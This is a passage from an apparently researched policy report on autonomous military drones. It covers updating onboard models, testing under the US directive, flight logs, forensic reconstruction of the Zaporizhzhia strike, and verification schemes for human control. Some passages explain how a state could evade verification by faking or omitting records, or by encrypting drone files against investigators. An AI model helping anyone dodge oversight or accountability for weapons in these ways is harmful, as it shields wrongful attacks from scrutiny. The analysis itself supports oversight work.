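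The risk of attacking the wrong vehicle also grows with the distance the targets could have travelled. At 30 kilometres an hour, tanks that scattered two minutes before the swarm arrived could be up to a kilometre away, somewhere in an area of about three square kilometres. If they scattered as soon as the scouts saw them, 20 minutes before the swarm arrived, they could be up to ten kilometres away, in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose there are two other vehicles in each square kilometre and the drones have a 1 percent chance of attacking each one by mistake. The chance of at least one wrong attack is then about 6 percent if the drones search the smaller area, but a wrong attack is almost certain if they search the larger one.

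The directive's allowance for "fire and forget" weapons doesn't cover the order either. A missile fired at a formation seen seconds ago will probably have only the selected tanks in front of it. After 20 minutes the formation no longer exists, so that is much less likely.

On the most defensible reading, the swarm may attack a tank only if something has tracked that tank continuously since the commander selected it. A surveillance drone could do this, but it would need a working link to the swarm. Otherwise the drones should return or abort, unless the Pentagon has approved them as autonomous weapons. The wording allows other readings, because it doesn't define "discrete" further or set a time limit on a selection. Just Security adds that if the swarm broke the laws of war while hunting the scattered tanks, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

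In a letter about the pending rewrite of the directive, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) cited protections including geographic limits and the ability to terminate. A maximum age for target selections would strengthen both, and an onboard clock could enforce it even when every communications link is down.

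## Updating models in the field

A time limit or a boundary can limit the harm from a faulty model, but the fault remains until someone installs a better version. When a model runs on a remote server, engineers replace one file and every user has the new version within minutes. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, they have to update 1,000 copies, including some on drones that have no communications link or are packed in sealed crates.

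### From a missed truck to a new model

Suppose a reconnaissance drone starts missing trucks because their crews have covered them with a new kind of netting. The drone first has to keep images of the missed trucks. Its memory card can hold all the video, but the software can't pick out the missed trucks, because a detector that misses a truck reports nothing. The software can flag frames with low confidence scores or unfamiliar features, which will include some of the missed trucks.

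The images then have to reach the engineers. The table gives approximate transfer times, assuming that nothing interrupts the link.

| Data | Acoustic modem, 5,000 bits a second | Weak radio link, 100,000 bits a second | Good radio link, 10 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of compressed video (450 MB) | 8 days | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 100 selected images (20 MB) | 9 hours | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
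| A small detector (3 MB) | 80 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| A version number and file fingerprint (50 bytes) | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

With a weak link, most video travels home on the platform itself, if the platform comes home.

People then label the images by drawing boxes around the trucks. Labelling 1,000 images takes about eight hours, assuming 30 seconds each. Labellers who see only a few cropped pictures may not be able to tell what is under the netting, and they may be unable to contact the crew who could tell them.

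Engineers retrain the model on a mixture of new and old images, because a network trained only on new ones tends to get worse at what it could do before. They then compress the model again and retest the compressed version on the board that will run it. None of these steps needs a link to the platform, but the retrained model can be out of date if the video was slow to arrive. After three weeks, for example, the enemy may have changed the netting again.

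### Sending it out and taking it back

Before release, the developer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The platform checks the signature with a matching public key that it already holds, so it can do this without a connection. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it, though the model can still be a bad one. A poor connection matters more if someone steals the secret key, because platforms that are out of contact will keep accepting files signed with it.

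A transfer over a weak link often stops halfway, so the software has to keep what it has received and resume later. Crews can also update drones over a local network. Red Hat's *Northern lights* describes a demonstration in which one operator sent new models to an entire fleet with no connection to the outside world, though the operator's computer still had to reach each device.

A carefully designed platform writes the new model into spare memory beside the old one, runs a short check and only then switches over. If the power fails during installation, the old model still works. The platform then reports the model's version number and the file's fingerprint, which are small enough to send over almost any link. If no report arrives, the owner can't tell whether the installation failed or the report got lost.

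Rolling back to the old version needs no new transfer if the old file is still on board, but something has to trigger it. Software can easily detect a model that crashes or runs too slowly, but not one that runs normally while mislabeling tractors as trucks. A person usually has to discover that kind of fault and order the rollback over a communications link.

Rolling back also conflicts with the security rule that platforms should refuse files with lower version numbers than the one they have. The rule is needed because an old model with a known fault still has a valid signature. Developers can still roll back by signing the old model again under a higher version number.

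### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) set out to shorten this cycle for undersea vehicles that look for mines. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Alex Campbell, the unit's Navy lead, said faster updates are needed because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii and adversaries keep changing their tactics. The explanation appears in a case study by Latent AI, one of the project's five suppliers.

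The best-known result comes from a naval exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. These figures are consistent, since 3 percent of six months is between five and six days.

Suppliers' figures for update times differ. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives six days for retraining, down from 12 months, and six days for deployment to the vehicles, down from six months. If deployment follows retraining, a fix takes 12 days. A summary of the company's case study, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks for each step, which would cut the six-month deployment time by 92 percent. Latent AI reports an 18-fold reduction, which would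 shorten a six-month process to about ten days.

These accounts agree that update times fell from months to days or a couple of weeks, so the improvement is probably real and large. The exact figure of 97 percent is less certain. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the old process took *up to* six months, so the percentage may compare the slowest old update with a well-prepared exercise. Most of the detailed figures also come from companies that sell the software.

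In April 2026, while hunting for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand this work. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. That assumes the Navy already has enough sonar images of Iranian mines. The software can speed up the work ashore but not the retrieval of data from a submerged vehicle.

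### How quickly Ukraine retrains

Ukraine's drones and other uncrewed systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and the Defence Ministry adds new training data every day, according to *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, an October 2026 article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's platform for training drone models, holds more than five million labelled frames. At 30 seconds a frame, labelling them all by hand would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

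Software can speed up labelling by suggesting boxes for people to correct, but it won't suggest boxes for objects its model misses. In 2025 the ministry reported that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video. If labellers only checked its suggestions, the other 30 percent would go unlabelled, and the next model would learn to miss the same equipment.

The ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies, which gained access in September 2026, have to train their models inside a secure system and can't download the dataset.

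Published timings suggest an update cycle of weeks. UNITED24 Media reports that a new technology can go from idea to field test within weeks. Marc Wietfeld, head of the German ground-robot maker ARX Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that his company changes its software stack every two to three weeks. Neither figure is specific to routine model updates, because the first covers field tests of new products and the second covers a whole software stack, including navigation, communications and much else. A retrained detector could reach some drones sooner and others much later.

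### Old versions stay in use

Suppose that on any given day 30 percent of a fleet has a good enough link to install the newest model, and that developers release a new version every day. After each day's installations, 30 percent of the drones will have the latest version, 21 percent will be one version behind, about 15 percent two behind, and 34 percent at least three behind. Andreas Hellander, the head of Scaleout, wants to release several new versions in a single day or operation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. That would help drones adapt when they move from desert to city, but it would also leave more versions in use at once.

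Even with a single urgent fix, some drones keep running the old version for days. If 30 percent of the drones that still need the fix receive it each day, about 8 percent (0.7⁷) still have the fault after a week, or 82 in a fleet of 1,000.

This assumes that every drone has the same chance of connecting. If half the fleet has a 50 percent chance each day and the other half only 10 percent, the average is still 30 percent, but after a week about 24 percent of the drones still have the old model. Nearly all of these are in the poorly connected half. Poorly connected drones are also the most likely to rely on the onboard model with nobody watching, so the fault lasts longest on the drones that people are least able to correct.

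A known fault can also persist when the link works. The improved model may be too large for an older board. Crews may reasonably refuse an update the night before an operation, because they know how the old model behaves but not the new one. Each type of board needs its own compressed file, so a fleet with three types of board and four versions in use has 12 combinations to test. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, an interview with Hellander, lists safe updates across a mixed fleet among the hardest constraints.

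Owners can limit the harm from a faulty model without replacing it. An order to ignore one class of object might take 100 bytes, so it could get through a link too weak for a three-megabyte file. Developers can also give each model an expiry date, after which the drone flies only under a pilot's control. But some drones would then lose autonomous flight in the middle of a campaign because nobody could reach them with a new model.

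### A Swedish trial with the link cut

Scaleout's trial with the Swedish Air Force, which the company described in June 2026, tested what happens to this cycle during a break in contact. According to Tom's Hardware, the network had two computers on the ground, managed by software in the cloud. One, called ALPHA, was at an air base with a stable link. The other, BRAVO, was in a laboratory in Uppsala, and the testers weakened its connection and then cut it.

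While the link was down, BRAVO kept analysing images at full speed and stored its detections. When the link returned, it sent its backlog in order of priority: a signal that it was still running, critical alerts, signs of drift (changes in the data or the model's performance), model updates and routine measurements. If it had sent the oldest data first, an urgent alert could have been stuck behind hours of routine measurements, and the link might have failed again before the alert got through.

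BRAVO also continued "active learning" while disconnected, which in Scaleout's system means picking out the images most likely to be useful for training, not the model improving itself. Hellander told TechRadar that a person still labels the images and that a disconnected computer runs its last approved model.

The trial is useful evidence that the software can handle an interruption and catch up afterwards, but weak evidence about drones because it took place in a laboratory. A drone can run short of battery power or be shot down before it sends its backlog. BRAVO also couldn't have received a correction during the interruption if its model had been faulty.

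### Sharing changes instead of images

Scaleout's main product uses federated learning, which avoids moving the images. A central computer sends the current model to several sites. Each site trains its copy on its own labelled images and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The central computer averages these changes, usually giving more weight to sites with more images, and sends out the new model for another round.

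Suppose one site has 900 summer images, and training on them raises a certain parameter by 0.02. Another site has 100 images of snow, which lower the same parameter by 0.08. The average change is:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.08) = +0.01

Averaging raises the parameter for every site, although the snow images called for a lower value. It can therefore obscure local patterns, which is also Scaleout's criticism of centralised training. The company also offers a separately adapted model for each site, which would help the site with snow but add another version to test.

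Federated learning doesn't always save much data. For a model with three million parameters at four bytes each, one set of changes takes 12 megabytes, while an hour of video takes 450 megabytes. But training often needs many rounds, and after 38 rounds the site would have sent more data than if it had uploaded the video once. Compressing the changes helps, but a site with a poor link can still miss rounds or send back changes based on a version of the model that the other sites have already replaced.

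Secrecy is often the better reason to use federated learning, since military images can reveal where a unit is. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) says that no party sees another's raw data. This also makes sabotage harder to spot, because if someone trains a captured device on wrongly labelled images, the central computer receives only the changes to the model, not the images. The secrecy is also incomplete, since researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes in some cases. Hellander acknowledges that sites still have to secure, validate and audit the updates.

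The central computer that combines model updates can be close to the front. Oracle, which supplied hardware for a NATO-backed Scaleout project, reports that local command centres combined updates while cut off from central command. If two centres lose contact with each other, they will develop different models. When the link returns, they can average the two models, but neither centre's tests cover the resulting third model.

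### Learning in flight

With federated learning on ground computers, people can test the new model before a drone flies with it. A drone that adjusted its own parameters in flight would not need a link to do so, but people could not test the changed model before the drone used it. Hellander told TechRadar that onboard learning exists in research and that uncontrolled retraining during a mission "creates serious assurance problems".

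Ground tests are informative partly because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a network typically doesn't change after it is trained. If a drone makes 1,000 small adjustments to a thoroughly tested model in the first ten minutes of flight, it is then running a version that nobody has tested. The earlier results may still be roughly right, but nobody knows how far off they are. Two drones that take off with identical files will also collect different sensor data and land with different models.

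The drone has nobody on board to label its images, so it has to generate labels itself, which is sometimes reasonable. For example, if it recognises a truck at close range, its tracker can label the earlier, distant views of the same object as a truck. But if the object was really a tractor, the drone trains itself to repeat the mistake. Its confidence that tractors are trucks might rise from 0.6 to 0.8 without any new evidence, which could be enough to cross the threshold for an attack.

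A drone could partly test its own model by running it on 1,000 stored, labelled images after each round of learning and discarding any change that lowered the score. At 30 milliseconds an image, the test would take 30 seconds. It would catch a model that could no longer recognise tanks, but it would not show whether the model had learned the right thing about a new kind of netting, because the stored images don't include any.

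Some adaptation is much easier to test. If software may adjust only the image brightness, within fixed limits, engineers can try the whole range before the flight. They can't do that when three million parameters can all change at once.

### Quick to change, slow to approve

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons requires both fast updates and careful testing. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that a weapon's AI "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". If an autonomous weapon needs senior review, the reviewers must also verify before it is fielded that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements are sensible because slow fixes leave weapons with known faults for longer.

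After an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon's initial operational testing, any further change needs appropriate testing to make sure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. A six-day update cycle leaves little time for this. At ten field trials a day, testers could complete 60, and even if all of them succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate was probably below 5 percent. Showing that it was probably below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

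The directive requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are so substantial that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. The modified weapon then has to pass both stages of the review again, unless it gets a waiver for urgent need.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so the wording of the original approval matters a great deal. If a drone was approved for attacking warships on the open sea, retraining it to recognise the same ships in haze would probably stay within the approval, but adding patrol boats or letting it search harbours probably would not. It is less clear whether retraining alone changes the "algorithms", because the program code may stay the same while all the parameters change. The safer reading is that it can, since the parameters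 determine which objects the weapon attacks.

The conflict between updating quickly and reviewing thoroughly is worst when the enemy does something new. A new kind of decoy, for example, is a good reason to update the model within days, but it may also be a change in countermeasures that calls for a new review.

Another rule could fail to cover a retrained model. The Department of Defense may require new operational tests of the whole weapon when a change affects how it can move between operating states, such as searching and attacking. A retrained detector can make a weapon switch from searching to attacking twice as often without adding a state or a new way to move between states.

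The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so Project AMMO doesn't show that weapons can meet these requirements in six days. A vehicle that only searches for mines can get a new model without any of these reviews. If the new model is worse, the vehicle misses mines or reports rocks as mines. A missed mine can sink a ship, but the vehicle doesn't attack anything itself.

### Regression tests and staged release

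Regression tests are the quickest way to check an update. Engineers run the old and new models on the same stored images and simulated missions, then look for cases where the new model does worse. Suppose the old model is right on 950 of 1,000 images and the new one on 960. The new model may have corrected 40 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of those 30 involve people standing beside vehicles, the engineers should reject the new model despite its better score.

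Computers can repeat thousands of these tests overnight, and the directive calls for automated tools wherever feasible. The tests should include runs on the flight processor, where the satellite team found two faults that its simulations had missed. Engineers also need to compare each version with both its predecessor and the version officials originally approved. If each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point, ten updates can lose five points.

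Regression tests can only detect faults in situations that somebody has already recorded or simulated. A model retrained to find trucks under netting may start labelling market stalls as trucks, and if the test set contains no market stalls, the score won't change. The test set also becomes less informative with use, because developers gradually choose models that happen to do well on it.

In shadow mode, which Scaleout also uses, the new model runs beside the approved one on live data but controls nothing. People can compare the two models' outputs before they approve the change. This adds current conditions to the test, but running both models on a small drone takes more processing time. Two detectors that take 30 milliseconds each need 60 milliseconds per frame if they share a processor, so the new one may have to skip frames. Shadow mode also can't show where the new model would have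 steered the drone, since the approved one is still flying it.

Developers can then release the model to a few platforms first and to the rest later. If five drones make ten flights a day each, they complete 150 flights in three days. A fault that affects 2 percent of flights has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in that time, but one that affects 0.1 percent has only a 14 percent chance. Someone also has to notice the fault, which is unlikely with one-way attack drones.

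Staged release can make a new senior review less likely to find surprises, but it can't replace the review. Officials could, however, approve a plan in advance that sets out a range of future changes and the tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already approves such plans for AI medical devices, and makers don't need to submit a new application for changes within the plan. A plan for a weapon might allow retraining for new weather but exclude new types of target.

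Unarmed reconnaissance drones that fly without a link and return with their recordings would make a better first group for an update than platforms with good links, even though their results take longer to arrive. Developers will prefer the well-connected platforms because these can report problems and accept a rollback. However, developers would learn little from those flights about a drone that has been out of contact for an hour, with a drifting position estimate and nobody to correct it.

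## Reconstructing what an onboard model did

Drones in the same fleet can run different versions of a model, so anyone investigating an attack on the wrong vehicle must first find out which version the attacking drone was running. They then need to know what its camera recorded, how the model labelled it and what instructions people had given the drone. If the drone was out of contact and blew itself up, much of this evidence may be gone.

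### Five records

Suppose a drone sent to destroy a missile launcher hits a bus. An investigator needs five records to work out why.

An investigator first needs the model version, meaning the fingerprint of the exact file and the type of board that ran it. A version number alone may not be enough, because compression and hardware can both change a model's answers. With the right file and board, the investigator can run the model again.

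The inputs are the camera frames, the time, and the drone's speed and estimated position. The frames show whether the bus was in plain view, half hidden or washed out by glare.

The model's outputs are the boxes, classes and confidence scores, including the boxes the software discarded. If the model labelled the bus a launcher with a confidence of 0.62, the image was probably unclear. A confidence of 0.97 suggests a fault that will recur with other buses. If the model labelled the bus correctly and the drone hit it anyway, the fault is probably in the tracker or the steering code.

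The mission settings include the permitted targets, the area, the time limit, the confidence threshold and the response to a lost link. If the unit had lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 that morning, a label with a confidence of 0.62 would have passed only because of that change.

Finally, the investigator needs to know who approved the target or the mission, when, and what was on their screen. A commander who relied on video from two minutes earlier when approving an attack made a different decision from one who relied on a report from that morning.

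| Record | Model on a remote server | One-way drone without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Server log | Launch crew's copy, if they kept one |
| Inputs | Every frame that reached the server | Destroyed |
| Outputs and scores | Server log | Destroyed |
| Mission settings | Server log | Launch crew's copy |
| Authorisation | User account and time | Launch crew's records, up to the loss of the link |

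The owner of a cloud service can keep all five records in one place and search thousands of missions for the same mistake, although contracts may limit what the supplier can see. But the server has no record of what happens after an officer reads the model's answer from a screen and passes it on by telephone.

A unit that launches one-way drones can save three of the five records before take-off with almost no effort. The other two, the inputs and outputs, don't exist until the drone is flying.

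### How much a drone would have to store

Russia's V2U attack drone gives a rough idea of how much storage a small platform can carry. It has a 100-gigabyte drive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, and can fly for up to an hour, according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components*. Navigation data probably takes up part of the drive.

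The table assumes a detector that processes 30 colour frames a second, each 640 by 640 pixels. It also assumes 250 bytes per frame to record about five boxes, the position and the time, and 200 bytes for each event, such as a new target or a lost link.

| Record of a one-hour flight | Size |
|---|---|
| Every frame exactly as the detector received it | 133 GB |
| Compressed video | 0.45 GB |
| Every box and confidence score | 27 MB |
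| A log of 1,000 events | 0.2 MB |

The exact frames would not fit on the drive, while the compressed video would take up less than half a percent of it. But compression discards detail, so a model rerun on compressed video might give a borderline object a different score. A drone could store the compressed video, all the boxes, and the exact frames from the ten seconds before an attack. That comes to about 0.85 gigabytes.

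An event log is much smaller, but it leaves out anything the detector missed, as do the short reports a drone sends over a weak link.

Recovering the record is therefore a much bigger problem than storing it. An airliner's crash-proof recorder typically weighs four or five kilograms, more than the V2U's entire payload of 3.5 kilograms. Lighter recorders exist, but on an attack drone they would have to survive an explosion at close range. The drone could instead transmit its record before impact. Over a weak link of 100,000 bits a second, the event log would take 16 seconds to send and the full list of boxes 36 minutes. A jammed drone can send neither, and some drones have no radio at all.

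### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed a 19-year-old accounting student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made largely of foam and plywood, and volunteers first built it in garages before the Russian state paid for mass production.

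Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the drone chose its own final target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, they believe operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the end of the flight its software looked for an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone never reached such an object because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

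The hardware is the best-established part of this account. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of Molniyas that had attacked the city, but no antennas for contacting an operator. Reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza points out that the published investigation does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

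The evidence about the software comes only from the Ukrainian side. The Russians had not encrypted the computers, so investigators could open the stored files. They reported finding terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Air-defence officials also said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals.

Investigators had to infer the rest. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a simple autopilot can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that such a drone would not need a Jetson, but matching a camera view to terrain images also takes a fairly capable computer. The list of target types is much stronger evidence, since a drone that only navigates would not need one.

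The readable code is good evidence of what the software could do, though DroneXL goes further and calls it proof of what the hardware was doing. The code doesn't show what the model detected in the last seconds of this flight. That would take a log of the model's outputs, and neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions one. The drone was probably meant to choose its own aim point, but nobody has shown publicly that it had chosen one before it hit the wall.

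The collision also looks more like a failure of navigation than of target selection. A drone with fixed coordinates, or one with a human pilot on a bad video link, could have hit the same building. People chose to attack a petrol station. According to DroneXL, the city's acting mayor said Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people.

Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the US definitions depends on its orders. If operators selected a particular station and the software chose only which tank to hit, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, says operators can instead give a drone a direction and a type of object to look for, such as a warehouse. A drone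 with those orders selects its own target. If Ukraine published the recovered mission settings, they could help show which kind of orders this drone had.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports this only as what experts believe. There may well have been earlier cases with less evidence. CSIS's study of Russian drones had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, and Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian technology site Mezha that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market.

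### What teardowns of the V2U can establish

Ukrainian military intelligence had been finding the same Nvidia computer in Russian weapons for more than a year. In June 2025 the agency said the V2U's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). However, the agency's component database listed automatic targeting only as "possible", according to SMG Conferences. Finding a computer and a camera in a drone is enough to show that automatic targeting was possible, but not to prove that the drone used it.

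The communications equipment also varies between V2Us. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes one with a modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so it could have exchanged data with people over the phone network. Mezha shows a later one without that modem. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that by February 2026 investigators had found a V2U with a mesh modem, which lets drones relay signals to each other and can carry live control. A similar modem was found in a Molniya. A missing antenna on one drone is therefore weak evidence about how operators controlled another of the same type.

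The same hardware can fly in different modes. On some V2U test flights, a person picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch, according to DroneXL.

CSIS concludes that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous, meaning it can navigate and select targets without outside communication. The evidence is the absence of control equipment, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour, which includes flying in groups that seem to coordinate by coloured or other visual markings. Behaviour can also count against autonomy. When the maker of Russia's Lancet drone took credit for hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the video and told CSIS that the final manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they are inferences from outside evidence about something a log could have recorded directly.

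### Why the Libyan case is still disputed

The argument over Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya shows how little an investigation can establish without such evidence. The 2021 United Nations report that prompted it presented no recovered software or record of an individual attack, and it did not identify anyone a drone had killed without an operator's involvement. Its wording also left unclear whether the drones had attacked without a data connection or were only able to. The manufacturer says an operator has to approve each attack.

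*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) still says only that early autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020. The Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented, with a date, a place, known victims, identified hardware and files that investigators say they have read. Both cases lack evidence of what the software detected and decided on a particular flight.

### Encryption protects the owner in two ways

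Investigators learned so much in Zaporizhzhia largely because the Russians had left the computers unencrypted. Armed forces have good reasons to encrypt them. Anyone who captures an unprotected drone can read its list of targets, copy its model and test disguises against it. The terrain images may also reveal the drone's route. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Such disguises are easier to plan when defenders know which objects the drones target.

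Encryption would also keep the same files from a court, a UN panel or a journalist. Russia could use widely available software to encrypt the files on its next batch of drones, and investigators who recovered the hardware after a similar strike might then learn almost nothing about the model.

A flight log is easier to protect than a model if a drone is captured. The drone can encrypt its log with a public key, and only the matching private key, which the owner keeps off the drone, can decrypt it. But a model has to be readable while it runs, so the drone must also carry the means to decrypt it, and engineers can only make that hard to extract.

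A drone's owner could let investigators check its model later without revealing the model to an enemy. Before the drone flies, the owner would give a neutral organisation a fingerprint of the model file, which doesn't reveal the model. After a disputed attack, investigators would examine the model in a secure room and recalculate its fingerprint to confirm that it was the same file. They would still need evidence that the drone had carried that version, perhaps from a signed report the drone sent at take-off.

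Reconstruction depends on the owner's cooperation. A government that wants to show its drone worked properly may agree to open the files, but one accused of a war crime has a strong reason to refuse, and good encryption prevents investigators from reading the files without its help.

### Sealing the record of a human decision

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to check human control without exposing military secrets. Gubrud, a physicist at Princeton, and Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. The treaty they had in mind would keep remotely operated weapons legal.

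The same drone can be either kind, depending on its software. Armed forces would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their code, and the owner could load a different version soon after they left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggested checking individual attacks afterwards.

In this scheme, the operator's console records the video on the screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the commander, who each have a physical key that the weapon needs to work. The state keeps the part of the recording from just before and during the order to attack as the official record.

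A device called a glass box, whose design is public, then calculates a hash of the record, the same kind of fingerprint that developers use for model files. The box stores the hash with the time of the order, and international inspectors periodically collect these entries without seeing the records. If the inspectors later question an attack, the state hands over its record and they check that it still matches the hash.

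A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. Just after the attack, the console sends its entry to this box over the link. If the order came before the shot and the entry arrived, inspectors have good evidence that the weapon was in contact with that console.

The scheme needs very little data. A typical hash takes 32 bytes and a time stamp takes eight, so the console entries for 10,000 attacks would fit in 400 kilobytes. Altmann argues that the cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks.

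The main weakness is that a hash shows only that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it. If an operator approves every target the software suggests after a half-second glance, the record is still valid. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring commanders to tell combatants from civilians without relying on machine recognition. That standard is demanding, and a video of someone's hands is poor evidence that they met it. Gubrud and Altmann also acknowledge that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person, since one soldier can use another's key.

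One-way drones destroy the glass box they carry. In Altmann's later version, the drone sends its data to the control station just before the attack, which requires a working link. Suppose an operator marks a truck, the console seals a record of that decision, and jamming cuts the link ten seconds later. The record is good evidence that a person chose that truck, but it doesn't show whether the drone hit it or lost it behind some trees and attacked another. Investigators could compare the marked position with the crater's, but they might not be able to reach the site.

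A state could also cheat by faking records or by leaving an attack unrecorded. If 1 percent of the records are fakes that inspectors would recognise, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Sampling can't reveal an unrecorded attack, so Altmann suggests looking for other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect records and inspections together to deter most violations. That seems optimistic, since in 2024 Altmann still listed methods of cheating, and rules for weapons that destroy themselves, as work to be done.

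The full scheme also needs a treaty, and countries were still discussing a ban at the UN in 2026. But an armed force could start sealing records for its own investigators without waiting for other countries. Adding the model's fingerprint and its detections to those records would be sensible, because the records in the original proposal mainly cover what people did.

### Auditing inside the Pentagon

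The US directive on autonomous weapons requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. This should help an internal investigator find out which data went into a model and who tested it. But that wording doesn't guarantee access for anyone outside the department. The requirement also doesn't by itself mean that each attack must be recorded, so a manufacturer could document its training data thoroughly and still sell a drone that keeps no flight log.

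GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined ten projects from different parts of the Pentagon, including some for automatic target recognition. Officials on seven projects said people or software would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while officials on the other three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six projects had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

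Those principles come from a 2021 memo that encourages real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, stressed that the memo was not a binding instruction. The department's guidance for project teams, Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, also recommends continuous monitoring to check that a system still meets its goals and that its input data remain valid. Nobody can monitor a drone in real time when it has no link, so its developers would have to decide in advance which records to keep and how to recover them.

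The survey is small, and GAO warns that its results can't be applied to the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. The answers date from the summer of 2025, when some of the projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may mean that nobody had decided yet. The right time to decide is early in development, because adding a recorder to a finished drone can mean changing its weight, wiring and software, and then testing it again.

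The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to resolve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported.

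A drone can store every detection from an hour's flight in about 27 megabytes, and engineers who recover those files can find and fix faults sooner. Hegseth has extended his case for speed to military AI, calling delay a greater risk to the United States than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't do quite what people want). That is a reason to avoid long reviews, but hardly a reason to avoid keeping flight logs.

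## Cloud-only supply as a limit on weapons use

Once a model is installed on a drone, the drone's owner decides whether to keep a flight log, and the company that trained the model has no say. A company can keep more control by withholding the model file and running the model on a server that receives customers' requests and returns only the answers. OpenAI relies on this arrangement to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Hosting gives a developer considerable control over its model, but much less over how a weapon uses the answers.

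### What the developer controls
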